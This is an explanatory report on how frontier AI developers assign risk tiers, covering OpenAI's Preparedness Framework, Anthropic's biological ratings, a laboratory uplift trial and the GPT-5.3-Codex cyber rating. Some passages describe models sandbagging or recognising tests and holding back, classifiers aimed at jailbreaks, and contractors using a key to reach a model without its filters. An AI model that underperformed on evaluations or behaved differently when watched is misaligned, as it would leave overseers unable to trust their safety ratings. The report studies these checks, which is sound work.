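# When frontier AI risk tiers assign the wrong severity level: causes, consequences and checks

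## How risk tiers work and what a wrong rating changes

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets rules for handling dangerous capabilities in its most advanced ("frontier") models. The developer names those capabilities, explains how it will test for them, and lists the safeguards it will apply to any model that has them. Safeguards include training a model to refuse certain requests, monitoring its use, and protecting its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. Most frameworks sort models into risk tiers, which are named levels of danger that each require a fixed set of safeguards.

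Developers began publishing these documents in 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, lists what they share. The common elements include promises to halt development if a worrying capability arrives before the protections for it, to test models in a way that does not underestimate their capabilities, and to revise the policy periodically. Otherwise, the policies differ from company to company.

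A model's risk tier determines most of the developer's other duties. If the developer rates a model one tier too low (an under-rating), it has to apply fewer safeguards, and its staff can omit the additional ones the correct tier would require without breaking any company rule. If it rates the model too high (an over-rating), it pays for unnecessary protections, and its customers get a slower and more restricted product.

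### From threat model to sign-off

OpenAI's scheme is a good one to work through because the company publishes its tiers as a table. Version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The company acknowledges that this is a high bar and handles lesser harms by other means.

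The process starts with a threat model, which describes how a person or the model itself could use a capability to cause severe harm. OpenAI tracks a kind of capability only if it meets five conditions. The capability must have a plausible causal path to the harm, and evaluators must be able to measure it. The harm must be severe in the sense above, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It must also be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021. Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement (AI that speeds up AI research) currently qualify.

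OpenAI then sets two capability thresholds for each category. Each threshold describes an ability that moves a model into a higher tier. "High" covers models that significantly increase an existing danger, and "Critical" covers models that bring a meaningful risk of a threat with no ready precedent. The earlier version also had "low" and "medium" levels, which OpenAI dropped because it did not use them in its day-to-day work.

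| Category | High: the model can... | What a High rating requires | Critical: the model can... |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | give people with basic technical training real help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in making known threats | Security controls; misuse safeguards before outside release | enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, with lab equipment attached, make a biological threat from start to finish with no human involved |
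| Cybersecurity | remove the bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyberattacks, by running whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities that matter in practice | Security controls; misuse safeguards before outside release; misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use | find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone |
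| AI self-improvement | help OpenAI's researchers as much as if each had gained a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Security controls | do AI research fully automatically: either a superhuman research agent, or a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

Misalignment safeguards protect against the model itself acting against its developers' intentions, rather than against people misusing it. At High, they are required only in the cybersecurity category. At Critical, the main duty in all three categories is to halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. A High rating therefore mostly delays release, while a Critical rating interrupts training, even if OpenAI never plans to sell the model.

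OpenAI then runs automated tests on every model that falls under the framework. For each test, it sets in advance a score that suggests the model may have crossed a threshold. Directly testing whether a model helps a novice build a weapon would be unethical, so the tests measure proxies. The biological tests, for example, check for sensitive knowledge across five stages of making a biological threat, from first idea to release, including how to fix laboratory problems.

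Test results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out the most a model can do. OpenAI aims to test a variant of the model that rarely refuses for safety reasons, using the strongest settings and the best supporting software available. It still treats the result as a lower bound, because users may later find better ways to elicit the capability. If the automated tests leave doubt, the company can order a "deep dive", such as laboratory studies with human participants or an assessment by an outside evaluator.

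The results go into a Capabilities Report, which goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across OpenAI. The committee can find that the model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a deep dive. No score determines the rating automatically, and the committee can weigh the evidence as a whole, including how far it trusts each test.

If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second document, the Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the harm could occur and matches each to a protection, with evidence that the protection works. The company can argue that malicious users cannot get the capability out of the model, that monitors would catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. The committee then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. If another developer releases an equally dangerous model without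 comparable protections, OpenAI can lower its own requirements, provided it says so publicly, judges that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stays more protective than the other developer.

The chief executive or a designee gives the sign-off, and the Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can make decisions without them. The board's safety committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. OpenAI brings in outside evaluators when it thinks a model warrants deeper testing and they are "available and feasible". A weakness of this arrangement is that the person who signs off on a rating also runs the business that a higher rating would slow down.

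### Which version is in force

OpenAI has announced that it will change Version 2, which dates from 15 April 2025. On 18 August 2026, after models under test had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set out a plan for an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current framework. The same day, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) and Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) described most of the current framework as dating from 2023. This description understates the 2025 revision, which changed the list of categories, cut the number of levels and introduced both of the reports described above.

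OpenAI does not seem to have issued the replacement yet, so version 2 appears to be still in force. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) records that the company applied version 2's Critical wording to a model named Astra on 1 September. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for two later models, came out on 17 November and has chapters on the same three categories. Its ratings, which the commentator Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), also use the same two levels. OpenAI rated both models Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology, and rated only GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement.

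On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It does not replace the older framework, which OpenAI (2026) still called "the foundation" of its approach when announcing the new one. The new framework numbers its tiers from 1 to 3, and for cyberattacks Tiers 2 and 3 largely repeat the older framework's High and Critical thresholds.

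### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind do it

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. In the versions used through 2025, the tiers were called AI Safety Levels and were modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. The levels graded safeguards, and separate capability thresholds, mainly for weapons of mass destruction and automated AI research, determined which level a model needed. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made that determination together and shared it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of the directors. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, so the policy now differs more from OpenAI's, which includes a written duty to halt.

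Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses Critical Capability Levels, which it defines separately for each risk instead of using shared levels such as High and Critical. Its distinctive feature is a buffer between the alert thresholds for the company's tests and the critical level, so that a warning should come before a model reaches that level. A warning obliges staff to prepare a response. In the 2025 versions, internal councils, including the AGI Safety Council, reviewed those responses. At all three companies, the rating came from insiders.

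### Four errors that look alike from outside

Four different failures can lead a company to release a dangerous model with too little protection. People tend to describe all of them as getting the rating wrong, but a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

The company may have set the threshold in the wrong place, so that a model gets the wrong tier even when the testers measure it accurately and the committee follows the rule. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique written when version 2 appeared, praised the new structure but still reported being "moderately worried about the thresholds, especially for cyber". The worry is reasonable, because a phrase like "reasonably hardened targets" could describe a small firm's network or a bank's. Some harms have no threshold at all. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in 2025, saying it did not fit the definition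 of severe harm, so no degree of persuasive skill can now raise a model's tier. A threshold can also be too low and burden harmless models. Outsiders can find a misplaced threshold more easily than the other three errors because the thresholds are public.

A rating can also be wrong when the threshold is sound but the company puts the model on the wrong side of it. Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is, as does sandbagging, where a model performs worse in a test than it would in real use. OpenAI says that it will either find a way of testing that overcomes sandbagging or assume a conservative upper bound. Scores can also overstate a model's capability if its training data included the test's answers. Even well-informed readers can be unsure which side of a threshold a model falls on. Mowshowitz doubted that the GPT-6.2 models deserved a Critical rating for biology but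 added that he was "not so confident that they don't". Settling such a question requires the full test results and often access to the model, but developers publish only part of the evidence.

A company can also choose the right tier and misread what it requires. OpenAI requires misalignment safeguards at High for "large-scale internal deployment" without saying how large that is, and the wording of this duty was later central to a dispute over a model called GPT-5.3-Codex. The Critical row has a similar gap. Read literally, it lets development resume once the company has specified adequate safeguards, but elsewhere in the same document OpenAI says that Critical models need sufficient safeguards during development, which implies that the safeguards are already built and switched on. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for what "sufficiently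 minimize" means in practice, but the critique quoted above found that the passages on safeguards gave no level of assurance, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The critique is right about the missing level of assurance, but its conclusion seems a little harsh on the whole document, since the duty to have security controls at High is definite enough.

Finally, a company may fail to carry out its duties even when everyone agrees on the tier and the duties that come with it. For example, it may promise in its Safeguards Report that a team will review flagged accounts, then never hire the team. Rereading the framework or rerunning the tests would not expose this failure, so someone has to check what the company actually does. OpenAI lets any employee report a suspected violation and commits to investigating, which leaves most of the detection to staff.

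These errors can also mask one another. A company that rates a model too high and then neglects half of the resulting duties may end up doing about what an accurate rating would have required, but its staff will have learned that the ratings are negotiable.

### Coarse bands and unlike risks

Even a correct rating loses information. Engineers have long argued about this in risk matrices, the grids that rate a hazard by bands of likelihood and severity. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the best-known critique, by the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox, shows mathematically that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously rank only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, less than a tenth in one example. They give identical ratings to risks of very different size, and sometimes rate the smaller risk higher. When the likelier hazards are milder, Cox found, a matrix can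 lead to decisions worse than random ones.

A risk matrix can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Suppose a hazard counts as "likely" if its probability is above 10% and "extreme" if the loss would be above $10 billion, and only hazards that are both get the top rating. Hazard A has an 11% chance of costing $11 billion, an expected loss of about $1.2 billion, and gets the top rating. Hazard B has a 9% chance of costing $200 billion. Its expected loss is $18 billion, about fifteen times as large, but it is rated one band lower because its probability is just under 10%.

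OpenAI's table ranks models on one scale, capability, with the severity of the harm fixed and the likelihood left to the committee's judgment. Because it isn't a risk matrix, the reversal in the example does not carry over directly, but the loss of resolution does. The threshold of "thousands" of deaths has no upper limit, and OpenAI puts the possible toll from a Critical biological threat in the millions. OpenAI also lists the same duties for a model that barely clears the High threshold for cybersecurity and one that falls just short of Critical. The *Frontier Governance Framework* starts counting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, while the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or injuries and hundreds of billions of dollars. These thresholds differ at least twentyfold in casualties and a hundredfold in money, yet both documents use much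 the same description of a hacking model.

Risk tiers are useful because staff can apply them quickly, outsiders can check them, and a company finds it harder to fudge a choice between two tiers than a probability with two decimal places. They cause problems when people treat everything in the same tier as equally urgent.

### When to choose the higher tier

A company often can't be sure whether a model has crossed a threshold, but it still has to pick a tier. It can do this using a rule from basic decision theory.

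Let p be the probability that the model is over the threshold. Let C be the cost of safeguards that turn out to be needless, and L the expected loss from leaving out safeguards that the model did need. A company that picks the higher tier makes a mistake only if the model is really below the threshold, so its expected cost of error is (1 − p) × C. A company that picks the lower tier makes a mistake only if the model is over, at an expected cost of p × L. The higher tier is the cheaper gamble when (1 − p) × C is less than p × L, which rearranges to:

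p > C / (C + L)

Safeguards also cost money when they are needed. The formula accounts for this if L is the loss they would have prevented minus their cost.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that needless safeguards cost $50 million (C) and the expected loss from missing ones is $5 billion (L), equivalent to a 2.5% chance of a $200 billion disaster. Then C / (C + L) is 50 / 5,050, or just under 1%. The company should therefore choose the higher tier once it thinks there is about a 1% chance that the model is over the threshold.

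But suppose the developer bears only 2% of the loss, through lawsuits and lost customers, while strangers bear the rest. Its own L is then $100 million, so a developer looking after its own interests would wait until p reached 50 / 150, or 33%. The developer and the public will want different ratings for any p between 1% and 33%, even if both are honest, judge the evidence correctly and agree exactly on p.

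With the same cut-offs, a model may pass a test and still belong in the higher tier. Suppose that before testing, the company puts p, the chance that the model is over the threshold, at 20%. The test misses one in ten models that are over the threshold and correctly clears 95% of those that are under. If the model passes, p falls by Bayes' rule to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.76), or about 2.6%, which is still above the public's 1% cut-off. To justify the lower tier, the test would have to miss fewer than about 4 in 100 models that are over the threshold, and few evaluators could vouch for that. The developer with the 33% cut-off would not have needed the test, since its starting estimate of 20% was already low enough for the lower tier.

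Companies do make precautionary ratings, which place a model over a threshold because tests cannot rule out that it has crossed it. OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold "even in the absence of direct evidence". In August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical level in Astra. It extended its monitoring of the model then, more than three weeks before it settled on the rating.

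The higher tier is not always right, because C can be large. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it monitors (inference means running a trained model), and reports "great cost and delays" to its research from tighter security. A halt in development would cost far more than misuse filters do. If it cost $2 billion, again an invented figure, and L stayed at $5 billion, the cut-off would rise to about 29%. L should normally be larger for a Critical rating, which lowers the cut-off, but the effect of C still explains why a company might readily accept a precautionary High rating and resist a precautionary Critical one.

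Outsiders also bear part of C. OpenAI warned that the extra checks on Astra could slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. If over-rating keeps a hospital's engineers from getting a model's help in patching a flaw, the harm will not appear in the developer's accounts, but a careful estimate of the public interest has to include it.

The rule also depends on accurate inputs, and L is the least reliable of them. Estimates of L for a harm that has never happened can differ by a factor of a thousand. If C is $50 million, the cut-off is 9% when L is $500 million and 0.01% when L is $500 billion. Both values of L could fall in the same tier, which is another form of Cox's complaint.

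### How precise the published frameworks are

An outsider can't apply the rule, or check whether a developer has applied it, without knowing how much risk the developer will accept, and published frameworks rarely include this. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A composite of the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%, which means much of what the graders wanted did not yet exist at any company. Almost all of the companies failed to quantify the risk they would tolerate, to specify capability thresholds at which they would pause development, or to search systematically for unidentified risks.

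The low marks should be interpreted cautiously. The criteria come from industries with decades of accident data, which AI developers lack. The graders also scored only documents, and a company could behave cautiously under a vague framework or ignore an exact one. Some of the frameworks have changed since they were graded. OpenAI's Critical row appears to be an exception on pausing, although the company decides for itself when it has specified enough to resume.

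The missing risk tolerance is harder to excuse. OpenAI states how large a harm it wants to prevent, but not what probability of that harm is acceptable. Two members of its Safety Advisory Group could agree on every fact in a Safeguards Report, yet one might accept a 1% chance of severe harm and the other no more than one in a million. The framework has no standard for resolving that disagreement.

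## Biological risk ratings made when tests could not rule danger out

Between May and August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each announced that a new model might be able to help people make biological weapons, though none of them had shown that it could. Anthropic and OpenAI gave their models precautionary ratings, and Google reported that its model might have reached an early-warning level. Researchers have since tested some of these models with novices in a real laboratory, and the results give some reason to think the ratings were too high.

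### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a level it had not used before. The capability threshold for ASL-3 covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use such a weapon. Anthropic measured this help, called "uplift", against what people could do with the tools of 2023. It concentrated on biology because a pandemic could do the most damage.

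Most of its tests were "rule-out" tests. A low score is evidence that the model falls below the threshold, but a high score doesn't prove that the model has crossed it. Proving that requires a "rule-in" test, which is much harder to run and usually involves human participants.

In Anthropic's one trial with people, groups of 8 to 10 had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. Graders from the consultancy Deloitte gave the internet group an average score of 25% and the Claude Opus 4 group 63%, or 2.53 times as much. Anthropic had worked out beforehand that uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 times or more would add significant risk. Claude Opus 4's uplift was below the 2.8 limit, and every participant's plan contained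 a critical failure, but Anthropic judged the result too close to the limit to rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

That caution seems right with such small groups. If the internet group had averaged 20%, the other group's 63% would have been 3.15 times as high, which is over the lower line. The upper line of 5 times was less well chosen, because no model could have reached it. The internet group scored 25%, so even perfect plans from the other group would have scored only 4 times as high.

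The remaining tests pointed in different directions:

| Test | Anthropic's line | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks, done by the model as an agent | Below 50% rules the threshold out; above 80% rules it in | 83% on one, 72% on the other |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above it, as the previous model already was |
| Questions on biological weapons | As good as experts on 27 of 33 | Better than experts on 17 |
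| Designing DNA that gets past gene-synthesis companies' screening | A workable design that also evades several screening methods | Managed one or the other, never both |
| Four sets of general laboratory questions | Human level on all four | Human level on three |

Deloitte's biosecurity staff also spent three days questioning the model as an adversary might. They found substantially more risk in some parts of the process of making a weapon, along with errors that would have stopped many real attackers.

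Anthropic released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, at the same time and left it at the lower level. It scored 55% and 63.5% on the virology tasks, in a middle band where Anthropic's rule required more evidence. Some of that evidence came from the planning trial, where people using Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high as the internet group. But the trial used an earlier and probably less capable version of the model, so the evidence for the lower rating was a little weaker than it appears from that result.

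When Anthropic announced its decision to apply new protections to Claude Opus 4, it wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them. It also said its policy required the higher level of protection for any model it had not yet found to be sufficiently far below a threshold, which would have made the step mandatory. But its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) presents the step as partly voluntary. After its previous model, the company had decided to apply the protections to its next leading model whether or not tests showed they were needed, so that it could practise using them before the need was certain. It reserved the right to remove them if further testing cleared the model.

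The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that read what users type and what Claude answers and block a narrow range of material on biological weapons. They are mainly meant to stop "universal jailbreaks", prompting methods that reliably get around a model's refusals. Anthropic also added slower monitoring after the fact, offered rewards for reporting jailbreaks, and watched public forums and black markets for jailbreaks in circulation. It protected the model's weights with more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave the company's systems, so that copying a file as large as a frontier model would take a long time.

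### ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

In July 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and operate software for a user. It was the first product OpenAI rated High for biology (Fortune, 2025). A model meets OpenAI's threshold for High if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI wrote that it did not have "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT Agent could do this, but had "chosen to take a precautionary approach". On OpenAI's dangerous-capability tests, the model did about as well as o3, an earlier model without that rating. The higher rating therefore seems to reflect a change in how much doubt OpenAI would accept more than higher scores.

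OpenAI's High rating triggered refusal training for requests with both peaceful and harmful uses, classifiers that run all the time, monitors that read the model's reasoning, and a process for acting against abusive accounts. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for choosing High without definitive evidence. OpenAI then rated the reasoning version of GPT-5 High in almost the same words it had used for the earlier rating.

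Google's case was milder. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported from Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) that the model might have reached the alert threshold for "Uplift Level 1", one of Google's Critical Capability Levels, which concerns significant help to attackers with few resources. The alert threshold comes before the level itself, so Google could issue this warning without conceding that the model was dangerous enough to need a fixed set of protections.

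Anthropic had the most direct evidence of the three companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven AI developers, lists a trial with human participants only for Anthropic. OpenAI and Google appear to have relied on tests of the models themselves and on expert judgment.

### Why the tests leave room for doubt

One problem is that models become too capable for the tests. Anthropic described the virology questions with images as saturated because even its previous model had beaten the experts' average, so another high score would give raters almost no new information. A set of "creative biology" questions posed a similar problem. Claude Opus 4 averaged 45% and the previous model 41%, while the test's makers expected human experts to score about 10%. Anthropic gave the result little weight and warned of a "frog-boiling effect",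 in which a series of small gains hides the crossing of an important line.

The score can also depend on how testers count repeated attempts. When Anthropic took the best of 30 attempts at each creative biology question instead of the average, Claude Opus 4's score rose from 45% to 81%. Anthropic preferred the average, arguing that an attacker couldn't tell which of the 30 answers was right. This is fair, but an attacker with some expertise, or the means to try several answers, would get more from the model than the average implies. For the virology tasks, Anthropic used the more cautious method of counting the model's best results over five attempts.

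A larger difficulty is that a good written answer does not amount to working laboratory skill. Much of that skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing a job and find hard to put in writing. Anthropic's planning trial measured only what people could write down. Anthropic acknowledged that experts disagree about how much of a barrier tacit knowledge is, and that it relied on a probabilistic model to estimate real-world uplift from test results.

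Weak elicitation adds error in the other direction, because the tests then understate what a model can do. To see the full ability of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic tested versions that had not been trained to refuse, but the released version scored higher on one of the virology tasks. Anthropic also ran the general laboratory questions without search or bioinformatics tools, which a real user could have.

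Models may also recognise a test and behave differently in it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, argued that it could undermine test results quite a bit, and more so if the model were dangerous. Both were discussing tests of whether a model acts as its developers intend, not tests of biological skill. However, the same weakness would do the most harm to rule-out tests in biology, because a model that held back would produce the low score that reassures a rater.

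### A trial in a real laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, directly tested whether AI answers help novices do laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience, to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Everyone first had a four-hour lesson in using AI.

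Participants then worked alone in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They attempted five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus that laboratories use to carry genes, and measuring RNA. The middle three tasks model the core of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants got a goal for each task but no protocol, and had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The people who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

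Four of the 77 participants with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6.

The interval is wide because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and specialists and skilled forecasters had also expected far more successes than occurred. At the observed rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

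Measures of partial progress were more favourable to AI. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Across the later four tasks, a larger share of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. When they pooled the results in a model chosen after the trial, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The results probably reflect a modest benefit that the trial was too small to measure precisely.

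The participants' records may explain why the effect of AI assistance was modest. For the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, and heavy users did no better at cell culture than light users.

The trial included Claude Opus 4, so the result bears directly on Anthropic's rating. It added GPT-5 partway through, and Hong and colleagues do not list ChatGPT Agent. Anthropic derived its uplift thresholds from an analysis of real-world risk and then applied them to written plans, which it considered a weaker proxy. The laboratory trial's whole confidence interval lies below 2.8, the highest uplift that Anthropic considered acceptable, so by that standard the trial favours the lower tier.

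There are several reasons not to read too much into this. The participants received a working laboratory and a list of tasks, while Anthropic's trial had covered the whole route to a weapon, and a model could help a lot with planning but little with laboratory work. They also worked alone, could not study the tasks at home, and stopped after eight weeks, whereas Anthropic's threshold includes groups, and a determined group would not keep to those limits. Hong and colleagues warned against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case. Mowshowitz was not very worried by uplift of 1.42 times. He would worry about a speed-up of ten times or more, and above all about AI letting people do things they could not otherwise do at all.

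The trial suggests that the 2025 ratings were somewhat too high for the help those models gave unskilled people working alone. The companies' decisions may still have been reasonable, because they chose their tiers before the trial had finished, and under the C / (C + L) rule even a small chance of being over the threshold can justify the higher tier when the possible loss is a pandemic. The result also can't rule out danger from a model released in 2026, because Hong and colleagues didn't test stronger models or people with any real training.

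### What needless filters cost

Over-rating a model's risk particularly affects biologists, because their ordinary questions resemble those a filter has to stop. Anthropic called false alarms "inevitable" but expected them to affect only a narrow range of traffic, and it described the extra computing as moderate. It exempts organisations from some blocking once it has checked their legitimacy, security and record of following its rules. The exemption helps established institutes more than students or new companies.

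False alarms are hard to avoid because real attackers are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of every 100 million exchanges come from someone trying to build a weapon. A filter that caught all 10 and wrongly blocked only one in 10,000 harmless exchanges would block about 10,000 harmless exchanges, or about 99.9% of everything it blocked.

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a public model from 2026, with a deliberately broad biology filter and narrowed the filter over the following weeks. It estimated that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed general access by "weeks or months". Launching with the broad filter gave other users earlier access but blocked harmless questions from researchers, although a delay would have kept the model from those researchers too.

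A precautionary rating is also hard to reverse. Anthropic promised to reconsider the protections on Claude Opus 4 if it could show that the model was below the threshold, but new models are usually more capable, so it is harder to show that they fall below it. If nearly every leading model ends up in the higher tier, no one can use the tier to tell which of them needs the most attention.

### Eleven months without the filter

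In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a failure of the opposite kind. It had chosen the higher tier for its models but had not applied that tier's safeguard to one stream of traffic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which quotes the company's August risk report, gives the fullest account. The traffic came from Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate their answers. The biological classifiers did not run there from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with them, until April 2026.

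About 50,000 contractors had access to the models and generated around 133 million exchanges. Most of them could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but many had no screening capable of stopping even the less sophisticated attackers that Anthropic worries about. In a footnote, Anthropic conceded that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of the vendors.

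A software flag meant for internal use caused the gap. It turned off both blocking and logging, so the monitoring that should have backed up the filter had no data. Mowshowitz, who places the disclosure in the report's chapter on biological and chemical weapons, was troubled by how long such mistakes last and how much traffic they affect. The gap had existed since the safeguard was introduced. In May 2025 Anthropic had listed classifiers "consistent across environments" among its measures for third-party systems, but whatever check this involved apparently did not cover the feedback platforms.

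After finding the gap, Anthropic had a later model, Claude Sonnet 5, read everything that people had typed during the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from exercises in which testers were trying to get harmful answers. The Next Web reported that staff read those 62 and a random 30 from the exercises and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of the conversations could have had both harmful and peaceful uses. This is only partly reassuring, because reading flagged transcripts cannot show how many dangerous ones Claude Sonnet 5 missed.

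Anthropic judged it very unlikely that the gap had increased real-world risk, but took it as a sign that similar problems might exist. It also corrected its February 2026 risk report, which had not considered the feedback platforms, and raised its estimate of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low".

Finding this error before it did any harm would have required sending a forbidden question through each route to the model to check whether the filter stopped it. In a separate incident on the same platforms, a few contractors obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the key gave them access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the blocking classifiers. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and cut off the access within 90 minutes.

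### The ratings of 2026

By 2026 Anthropic was treating its strongest models as able to help with known biological weapons, a threshold it calls CB-1. It was harder to judge whether they could help with novel weapons, the CB-2 threshold. Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities and placed it below CB-2, but described the CB-2 decision as "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also believed that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

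Anthropic has since narrowed the higher threshold from AI that could "significantly help" attackers develop novel weapons to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to The Next Web, Anthropic accepts that its models may give relevant attackers significant uplift but holds that they do not meet the new threshold. They might well have met the old one. Mowshowitz thought substitution for expertise was a reasonable main scenario but worried about watching only that one. He also argued that companies should need much stronger grounds to loosen a rule when a model is close to triggering it.

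Anthropic has kept strong filters on its public models. It held its judgment about Claude Fable 5.1 and novel weapons "with some uncertainty" and gave the model the same biological safeguards as Claude Fable 5. But the way it assigns tiers under uncertainty has changed. In 2025 it moved Claude Opus 4 up a tier because it could not rule out the higher one, while in 2026 it acknowledged similar doubt and kept its models below CB-2.

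The available tests could easily miss a sudden jump in a model's ability. Mowshowitz approved of Anthropic's use of trials with people and comparisons with experts, and found formal tests of technical knowledge less informative. Scores on a saturated question set barely change when a model improves, and trials with people are slow. Hong and colleagues' participants started on 26 June 2025, and the results appeared on 18 February 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had both released newer models before the laboratory sessions ended.

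## GPT-5.3-Codex and the dispute over what a High rating requires

OpenAI made its next precautionary rating in cybersecurity. On 5 February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software and can work through long programming tasks with little supervision. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity at launch. OpenAI wrote in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had no "definitive evidence" of High capability but could not rule it out.

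Within days, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of leaving out a protection that its own framework requires at High. OpenAI replied that the requirement did not apply, because it also depends on an ability that the model had not shown.

### The evidence for High

OpenAI reviewed past cyberattacks that did severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid detection. It paired each skill with a test, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach the warning score on all three.

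| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture the Flag, professional level | Exploit flaws to retrieve a hidden piece of text | Level with its successor | Level with its predecessor |
| CVE-Bench | Find and exploit real flaws in web applications, time after time | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber Range | Break into simulated networks from start to finish | 8 of 15 scenarios | 12 of 15 scenarios |
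| Irregular: network attacks | Carry out common kinds of attack on a network | 68% | 86% |
| Irregular: vulnerability research | Find flaws and write exploits for them | 75% | 72% |
| Irregular: evasion | Get past detection and monitoring | 52% | 53% |

Most of the change came from Cyber Range. In one scenario, earlier models had succeeded only when testers gave them the memory addresses they needed. GPT-5.3-Codex noticed that a server was running a modified program, found a copy, figured out how it worked and took over the server. But a pass requires only one success in 16 tries, so the result may be well above what the model does reliably.

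CVE-Bench, the test of reliability, seems to offer little support for a new rating. OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because the model did not operate consistently enough. The company ran 34 CVE-Bench tasks three times each, so the gap between 87% and 90% is about three attempts out of 102.

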